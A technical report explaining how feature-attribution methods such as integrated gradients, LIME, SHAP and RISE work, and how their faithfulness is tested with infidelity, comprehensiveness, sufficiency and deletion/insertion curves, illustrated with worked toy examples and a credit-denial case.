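# Testing feature-attribution explanations: deletion and insertion tests, brevity and human assessment

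## What a feature attribution is and why it has to be tested

A feature attribution is an explanation of a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. Engineers and researchers compute attributions for models that are too large to understand by reading their parameters, especially deep neural networks. They want to know what a prediction was based on, such as which pixels of a scan or which entries in a loan application.

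The features are the parts of the input that receive numbers, such as pixels, image patches, words or table columns. The score is the number the model outputs for the answer under study, usually a probability. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution formally. Let $F$ be the model, a function that turns an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ into a score between 0 and 1. An attribution is then a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a second input $x'$ called the baseline. The definition includes a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by considering what would have happened without it. For photographs, the baseline is usually an all-black image.

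*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example with a photograph of several sheep. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, reported a cow as well as sheep. The attribution for "cow", drawn as a heat map over the photograph, was highest on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. An attribution for "sheep" looks quite different, because each attribution is computed for one output rather than for the image as a whole.

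For text, suppose that a classifier of film reviews reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and gives a score of 0.90 for "positive". The crudest way to get an attribution is to delete one word at a time and record how far the score falls. With invented numbers, the result might be this:

| Word deleted | Score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.10 |
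| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| drags | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| any one of the other four | 0.90 | 0 |

The negative number for "drags" means the word counted against a positive verdict. Sorting the numbers ranks the features, and the first $k$ features form a rationale, a subset offered as the explanation. With $k = 2$, the rationale here is "superb" and "but". Papers differ in how they sort. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranks features from the largest value to the smallest, which puts "drags" last. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) picks the top features by absolute value, which moves "drags" up to third place, ahead of "acting".

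### How the main methods produce their numbers

Gradient methods start from the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended this idea to deep networks. Near a given image, a linear function approximates the network, and the slopes of that function (the gradient) serve as the weights. A single backward pass computes the slopes for every pixel, and the map of their sizes is called a saliency map.

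Slopes mislead where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the slopes along the way:

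$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions from this method always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The attributions in the table of words sum to 0.64, but if the classifier gives an empty sentence 0.50, the change from that baseline is only 0.40.

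Occlusion computes attributions without gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one region of an image at a time with a grey square. The region's attribution is the resulting drop in the classifier's score. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once and at random. It runs the model on many masked copies of the image, and a pixel's attribution is essentially the average score over the copies in which it stayed visible.

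LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates a model near one input with a simpler one. It treats words or superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) as features, switches off random subsets of them, and records the model's score for each variant. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features to those scores, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

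Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, they credit each feature with the change in score when it is added to the input, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this rule. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so practical versions estimate the average. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a linear model to masked inputs, much as LIME does but with a different weighting.

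Class activation maps apply to convolutional networks, image networks whose layers produce grids of activations, one grid (or channel) for each pattern the layer detects. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then sums the channels at each location. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues note in *Beyond Faithfulness* (2022) that Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, which ties it to one kind of architecture, whereas LIME can explain both convolutional networks and random forests.

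Several of these methods measure what a feature contributes by computing the score without it. But most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so these methods replace the feature with something else, such as grey, black, a blur or a value from another example. This report calls that substitute the removal rule; many papers also call it the "baseline". Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found the same idea in 26 methods, including occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP. According to them, the methods differ in three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarize the results as one number per feature.

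### Different methods, different answers

Those choices can change the attribution even for functions simple enough to work out by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the score rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, an attribution of (1, 0). The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can be changed from their baseline values to their input values. The minimum stays at 0 until both have changed, so the second feature gets all the credit in each order, and the average is (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what fact about the function would decide it.

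The same method can also give different attributions when only the baseline changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) as an example. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (½, ½). From (1, 0) it returns (0, 1), because $x_1$ already has its final value and only $x_2$ has to change. Both results are correct, but each is relative to its own baseline, so readers of a heat map printed without its baseline have to guess which comparison it shows.

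In both functions the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. *GRANITE* (2026), a paper on finding where explanation methods agree, reports that interactions and correlations between features are the two main sources of disagreement. If two columns of a table are always equal, a method that changes only one of them gives the model a combination that never occurs in the data. A method that accounts for the correlation never uses that combination, so it may split the credit differently.

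Krishna and colleagues measured how much attribution methods disagree on real models. They ran six methods on the same predictions: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a network that sorts news text by topic, they compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods. Most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning that at most about one word in eleven held the same position in both lists. This measure is strict because a word that slips from third place to fourth counts as a complete miss. Counting shared words in any order gave higher agreement for the gradient methods. The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.61, so about four words in ten still differed between these two closely related methods.

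The results for images were mixed. When all pixels were ranked, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which score superpixels, had a correlation of about 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may account for the gap, but the two pairs also differ in method. LIME and KernelSHAP agree partly because both fit linear models to masked copies of the image, and their agreement cannot show that either is right.

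Explanations from the same family of methods can conflict when only the settings differ. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. To explain its predictions, they altered patches of the image and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. They varied only the geometry of the patches and what filled them, and the resulting relevance maps were ambiguous and at times contradictory.

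Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 said that they had often met explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting pairs of explanations and asked how they settled the conflict, in 86% of the responses they either used a rule of thumb, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the network's training objective. That may spare practitioners some confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

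### No answer key

A classifier's accuracy can be measured against labels that people have given the images, but attributions have no such labels. One can inspect the weights of a linear model, but a trained deep network doesn't come with a list of how much each pixel mattered. Krishna and colleagues observe that the true importances are typically unavailable where people need these explanations.

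People cannot tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, stress that a strange-looking explanation can come from a fault in the model's reasoning or from a fault in the explanation method, and that inspection won't reveal which. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation looked wrong, but it may have been accurate. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could have learned to rely on it. It is just as easy to accept a wrong explanation because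 it looks right. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heat map that highlights only the car will look convincing but be wrong.

Even so, visual inspection was a common form of evidence for years. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three relied only on selected examples.

People want three different things from an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model's output depended on. Brevity is how few features it uses, or how much its scores are concentrated on a few. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is accurate. The newsgroup explanation was short and implausible, but very likely faithful.

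Faithfulness and brevity conflict. If thousands of features each contribute a little, no reader can take in the full list, as Ribeiro and colleagues argue, but a short list has to leave out some of the contributions. LIME balances the two by minimising the sum of the simple model's complexity and its mismatch with the real model near the input. Boggust and colleagues reject complete faithfulness as a goal for these methods. They argue that a printout of the network's weights would describe the model exactly but be useless to a reader, so any readable explanation gives up some faithfulness. This is a reason not to demand perfection, but a user still needs to know how much faithfulness a given explanation has lost.

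Mathematics alone does not supply that knowledge. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to derive a method from properties that any sound attribution should have. However, they concede that if a method may average over several paths from baseline to input, the Shapley calculation satisfies the same properties, and the two methods give different attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Attributions therefore have to be tested by experiments on the model itself. The standard experiment, which reuses a step found in many attribution methods, is to replace the features that the attribution ranks highest, run the model again, and measure how far the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of this test in 2017 but distrusted it, because an image with its most important pixels overwritten may look unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score could collapse for that reason alone.

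## What faithfulness means

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that many papers confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not match the real basis for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind in that setting.

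Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's reasoning would not need an explanation of it. Correct labels should not be used either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the wrong reasons. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights would show the model's actual reasoning.

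Jacovi and Goldberg also want to judge how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of just calling it faithful or unfaithful. Any readable explanation gives up some faithfulness, so a determined critic will always find some input where it goes wrong.

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can directly compare a heat map with a model's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use and found three unstated assumptions. The first is that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. The second is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without defending them. Heat maps rely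 on the linearity assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat them as claims about which parts of the input mattered most. Researchers can test such a claim by erasing those parts, but they first have to settle what the claim is.

### Three readings of one attribution

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts existing measures by the claim each one tests. In the film review from the previous section, "superb" had an attribution of 0.55 and "but" had 0.10. A reader could take these numbers as predictions of how far the score falls when words are removed. The reader could also take them to mean that the two words were necessary for the classifier's verdict, or that they were enough for it on their own.

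Infidelity tests the numbers as predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}a - \left[F(x) - F(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the attribution and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. The term $I^{\top}a$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds the results. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, this is the sum of the attributions of the deleted words. Deleting "superb" and "but" together should therefore lower the score by 0.65. If the score actually falls by 0.50, the squared error is 0.0225. Infidelity is the average of such errors, so lower is better.

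The tester's choice of distribution largely determines which method has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is optimal if the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. Occlusion is optimal if the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values are optimal if the tester sets random groups of features to zero, with a particular weighting of group sizes. (For occlusion and Shapley values, one first multiplies the optimal numbers by the input.) Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one formula covers many methods.

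Faithfulness correlation is a looser test of the same claim. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; F(x) - F(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

where $S$ is a random set of features of a fixed size and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with those features replaced. A value near 1 means that the sets with large total attributions are also the sets whose removal lowers the score most. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every attribution, because all the sets have the same size. An attribution can therefore have a perfect correlation while its numbers are badly wrong as predictions. The sets are also too many to try in full. Fifty features contain more than ten billion sets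 of ten, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

The standard measures for the other two claims come from a benchmark for text models. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets, including film reviews, fact checking and reports of clinical trials, in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. The benchmark measures how well a model's rationales agree with those passages, which bears on plausibility. For faithfulness it uses two formulas that need no human marks. With $R$ for the rationale, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the text without it and $x_R$ for the rationale alone, they are

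$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = F(x) - F(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness means the model needed the named words, and a low sufficiency gap means those words were enough on their own. DeYoung and colleagues call the second quantity "sufficiency", although lower values are better. Both can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when the named words were removed.

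Both formulas require a set of words, so DeYoung and colleagues first turn an attribution into a rationale by taking the $k$ highest-ranked words, where $k$ is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. Alternatively, they average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which is similar to the deletion and insertion curves in the next section.

### Needed words and sufficient words

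Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 for "positive" to any review that contains "superb" or "moving", and 0.1 to any other review. Its input is "A superb and moving film". A second classifier gives 0.9 when "not" and "bad" occur together, and 0.1 otherwise. Its input is "The film is not bad". The table compares different rationales for these two predictions.

| Text | Rationale | Score without it | Score of it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
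|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superb and moving film | superb | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A superb and moving film | film | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A superb and moving film | superb, moving | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The film is not bad | not | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The film is not bad | film | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The film is not bad | not, bad | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The word "superb" scores zero on comprehensiveness because "moving" is enough to support the same prediction without it. Here the zero shows that the explanation left out a second reason, not that "superb" was irrelevant. The word "film", which is irrelevant, also scores zero, so only the sufficiency gap distinguishes the two words.

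The explanation "not" fails on sufficiency instead. Its comprehensiveness is as high as it can be because the classifier needed the word, but "not" works only together with "bad". The large sufficiency gap therefore shows that the explanation is missing a word. "Film" has the same sufficiency gap, but its comprehensiveness is lower.

In either text, an explanation that names both words passes both tests but is longer. If there is room for only one word, naming "superb" is accurate as a claim about what was enough, but not about what was needed. Naming "not" is accurate only as a claim about what was needed.

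The same texts cause problems for attribution values. Removing either "superb" or "moving" alone changes nothing, so both attributions should be 0. But removing both lowers the score by 0.8, so the two attributions should add up to 0.8. For "not" and "bad", each attribution should be 0.8 and their sum should also be 0.8. No pair of numbers can satisfy these conditions in either text, because the linearity assumption requires the words to contribute independently and they do not. The Shapley calculation gives 0.4 to each word in both texts. A reader who saw only those values could not tell whether one word would have been enough or the classifier needed both.

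### How the measures reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They prove this with a constructed model that has four features, each present or absent. The model's score, scaled to a probability, is 1.00 when all four are present. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They compare three attributions, take the two highest-ranked features of each as the rationale, and compute infidelity for the removal of single features.

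| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B: (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | features 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C: (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | features 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different attribution does best on each measure. Attribution A has zero infidelity because it predicts every single-feature drop exactly. But it has the worst sufficiency gap, because its top two features, 1 and 2, produce a score of only 0.05 on their own. C does best on comprehensiveness because removing its top two features, 3 and 4, leaves only features 1 and 2, which give that same low score. B does best on sufficiency because its top two features, 2 and 3, keep a score of 0.35 on their own.

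Adding a feature never lowers the score in any of these calculations, so the reversals don't depend on unusual model behavior. The proof does not show how often they occur in practice. B's win also matters little, because with a gap of 0.65 its rationale loses most of the score.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues tested trained networks and compared rationales from gradients, LIME and attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that set how much each word's representation counts. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets but a worse sufficiency gap on five of them. The differences on those five were only 0.009 to 0.015, which is weak evidence of a real reversal. On the dataset of commonsense questions, the gradient rationales did slightly worse on sufficiency than randomly chosen words. LIME did best of the three methods on both measures in six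 of the seven datasets. The two measures can contradict each other, but they may still agree when one method is clearly ahead.

Attention weights were more plausible than gradients on six of the seven datasets, meaning they agreed better with the passages that people had marked, but gradients did better on comprehensiveness every time.

### Using the attribution values

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use attributions only to select the top $k$ words, so among those words, one with an attribution of 0.9 counts the same as one with 0.2. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, illustrate this with two toy methods that both pick "like" and "movie" as the top words but rank them differently. The standard measures give both methods the same result.

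Their soft versions remove part of a word instead of the whole word. A language model represents each word or word piece as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The soft sufficiency test keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's attribution and sets the others to zero. The soft comprehensiveness test sets each number to zero with that probability. If an embedding has 100 numbers and the word's attribution is 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps about 80 of them and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 20. Both tests cover every word, so nobody has to choose $k$. Zhao and Aletras also hope that partial removal will give the model less unnatural inputs.

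They divide each drop in the score by the drop that a blank input causes, to make results comparable across models. For sufficiency, they then subtract the ratio from 1 so that higher values are better.

Zhao and Aletras judged the new measures by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure gives an attribution method's explanation a better score than a random one for the same text. Across five attribution methods and four datasets, soft comprehensiveness averaged 0.529 against 0.394 for the standard version, and soft sufficiency 0.462 against 0.349. The soft measures were better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

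These are improvements, but from a low starting point. A measure that chose at random would score 0.5, and only soft comprehensiveness scores higher. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since the definition counts only strict preferences and the formulas set every negative change to zero. Diagnosticity also assumes that a method's explanations are more faithful than random ones, which is close to what the measures are meant to test.

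Another problem is that the soft measures treat an attribution of 0.8 as an instruction to keep 80% of an embedding, although none of the attribution methods defines it that way. There are also still two separate measures, soft comprehensiveness for which input the model needed and soft sufficiency for which input was enough. On a dataset of news articles, soft comprehensiveness had its highest diagnosticity of any dataset, 0.649, while soft sufficiency had its lowest.

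### An incompletely specified requirement

Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the faithfulness requirement itself. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which can be judged only against a definite claim, and that a list of words or a heat map does not itself determine what it claims. People can read it as a set of predictions, a ranking, the features the model needed or the features that were enough. In their view, "be faithful" is therefore an incomplete instruction. Someone must also specify which claim the explanation makes, and choose it based on what the explanation is for.

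*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also supports the premise that an explanation does not itself determine what it claims, and calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". It examines systems in which one network, the selector, picks words from a text and a second, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could work out the answer first and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

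To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, it recovered one system's decisions 69% of the time and another's 54%, where guessing would give 50%. They caution that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions. Still, the statement "the predictor saw only these words" can be true while its natural interpretation, that the meaning of the words led to the decision, is false. Jacovi and Goldberg would complete the requirement by also asking that what readers take an explanation to mean be true. Shanklin and colleagues look instead to the setting, including its rules and purposes.

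Noise in measuring a single quantity cannot explain why the measures disagree in the examples above. The rule behind the "superb" classifier is fully known and the arithmetic involves no sampling, yet the word gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness and a perfect score on sufficiency. Measurement error does exist, and researchers can reduce it once they have settled on a definition. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines measures of faithfulness and then gives estimators for them, with rates at which the estimates converge. More data would improve such an estimate, but it would not make the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores agree. Shanklin and colleagues concede that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be part of the definition in one setting and a matter of measurement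 in another.

The view that there is one correct notion of faithfulness, which most measures fail to capture, is harder to dismiss. Someone might hold, for example, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the named features. Shanklin and colleagues respond by rewriting eight published measures in a common form. All eight compare the model's score on the original input with its scores on altered inputs. They differ only in which alterations they make, which response they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Since all eight judge accuracy by the model's behaviour, Shanklin and colleagues infer that the dispute is about the details of the claim, not the concept.

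However, their common form admits only measures that compare scores, so every measure in it does so by definition. Consider two programs that both give 0.9 to reviews containing "superb" or "moving". The first looks for "superb" and stops if it finds it, while the second looks for "moving" first. They give identical scores to every text. For a review that contains both words, "superb" correctly explains the first program's computation but not the second's, and no comparison of scores could detect the difference. The difference would disappear only if models with the same predictions always reasoned in the same way, and these two programs are a counterexample. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures of the kind they studied. Their argument is convincing for those measures, but it leaves open whether faithfulness should depend only on scores.

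### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their view to lending, where legal rules govern explanations. In the United States, a creditor that turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

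Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their method compares the applicant's log-odds of default, which rise with the predicted probability of default, with those of an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

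Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notices helps determine which reference profile to use. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both aims favour a profile that only just qualifies. The procedure allows such a profile, although the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a much more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The official interpretation also gives some support, since one of its example methods compares applicants with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score. Its other example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a barely qualifying profile but don't require it.

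The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. An applicant whose file contained an error in that figure would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

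One can apply the two *ERASER* measures to the same applicant, using log-odds as the score and a reference profile with none of the four problems.

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| utilization, delinquency | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| utilization, credit history | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice chosen using Shapley values, which names delinquency and inquiries, does better on sufficiency, because those two factors alone account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5. A notice naming utilization and delinquency does better on comprehensiveness, because correcting those two would lower the log-odds by 7. Comprehensiveness seems to suit the notices' educational purpose better, because applicants want to know which corrections would help most.

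Even so, Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, just as deleting "superb" left the review's score at 0.9. A lender that ranked factors this way would give neither one any weight for the penalty, even if the penalty was the main reason for the refusal.

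## How deletion and insertion tests are run

Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap measure one rationale at a time, so someone has to decide how many features it contains. A deletion test doesn't require that decision. The tester removes features step by step, most important first, and records the score after each step. In an insertion test, the tester starts from an emptied input and adds the features in the same order.

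The steps of a deletion test are as follows:

1. Compute the attribution for one input and sort the features from most to least important.
2. Run the model on the full input and record the score.
3. Replace the next $N$ features in the ranking, using the chosen removal rule, then run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat step 3 until none of the original features remain, or stop at a preset limit.
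5. Plot the scores against the fraction of features removed and compute the area under this curve (the AUC).
6. Do the same for many inputs and average the areas.

For insertion, step 2 uses the emptied input and step 3 restores features instead of replacing them. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve drops early and the area under it is small, while the insertion curve rises early and the area under it is large. The model stays the same throughout.

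### From flipped pixels to areas

Bach and colleagues (2015) ran an early version of the test in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the score backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed, until every pixel has a share. They checked these shares on a network that reads handwritten digits. They scaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, which let them remove a pixel by multiplying its value by −1.

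Flipping the highest-ranked pixels first made the average prediction for the correct digit fall sharply, while starting with pixels whose attributions were close to zero made it fall very slowly. The comparison is needed because flipping any pixels damages the image to some extent. Some of the highest-ranked pixels were blank paper, and flipping those in a "3" turned it into an "8". The gaps on the left of a "3" are evidence that it is not an "8", so a heat map that highlighted only the ink would have missed part of what the network used.

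Flipping works for these digits because almost every pixel is black or white. Photographs have no such opposite, and Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided photographs into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled each removed square with random values. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

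$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[F(x^{(0)}) - F(x^{(k)})\right] \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC is the average drop from the original score, so high values are good. The deletion AUC averages the scores themselves, so low values are good.

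Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They removed the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated the process ten times because the removed squares were filled at random. They also removed squares in random order for comparison. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Only the comparison with random order revealed that gradient maps did worse than random removal on one of them. The network had learned from a different collection of photographs, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its gradients were unreliable on these less familiar images.

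Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion areas that most later papers use, along with their RISE method. Their score is the probability of the predicted class. For deletion they set pixels to zero, but for insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpen it region by region. They explain that a classifier could classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon, and that a blurred canvas creates fewer sharp edges. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

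They compared four methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the results for the ResNet50 classifier:

| Method | Deletion AUC (low is good) | Insertion AUC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Both tests put the methods in the same order, and they did so again for VGG16, an older classifier.

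### A worked example

Suppose a model's score is the sum of the contributions of four features, which are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Removing a feature sets its contribution to zero, so the score is 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one. The table shows the score after each step for a correct ranking and for the same ranking reversed.

| Test | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | AUC |
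|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct ranking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Insertion, correct ranking | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Deletion, reversed ranking | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6875 |
| Insertion, reversed ranking | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3125 |

The areas come from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. In the first row, the average heights of the four segments are 0.75, 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025. Each segment covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area is the sum of these heights, 1.25, divided by 4. If the ranking is random, each removal takes away 0.25 on average, so the average curve is a straight line and both areas average 0.5.

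Even the correct ranking cannot give a deletion area below 0.3125 here. If the first feature had contributed everything, the best area would have been 0.125. The area therefore depends partly on how widely the model's reliance is spread over the features, which makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. Petsiuk and colleagues report better insertion areas for ResNet50 than for VGG16, but all four of their deletion areas were better for VGG16. They nevertheless write that their values were better for ResNet50 and attribute this to ResNet50 being the better classifier.

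### Only the ranking counts

The attributions in this example could be the true contributions, or they could be 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The order is the same, so the tester removes the same features at the same steps and gets the same areas. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) demonstrates this by rescaling the values of a heat map of a bird photograph. Some of the resulting maps were diffuse and others were concentrated on a small spot, but their deletion and insertion areas were identical.

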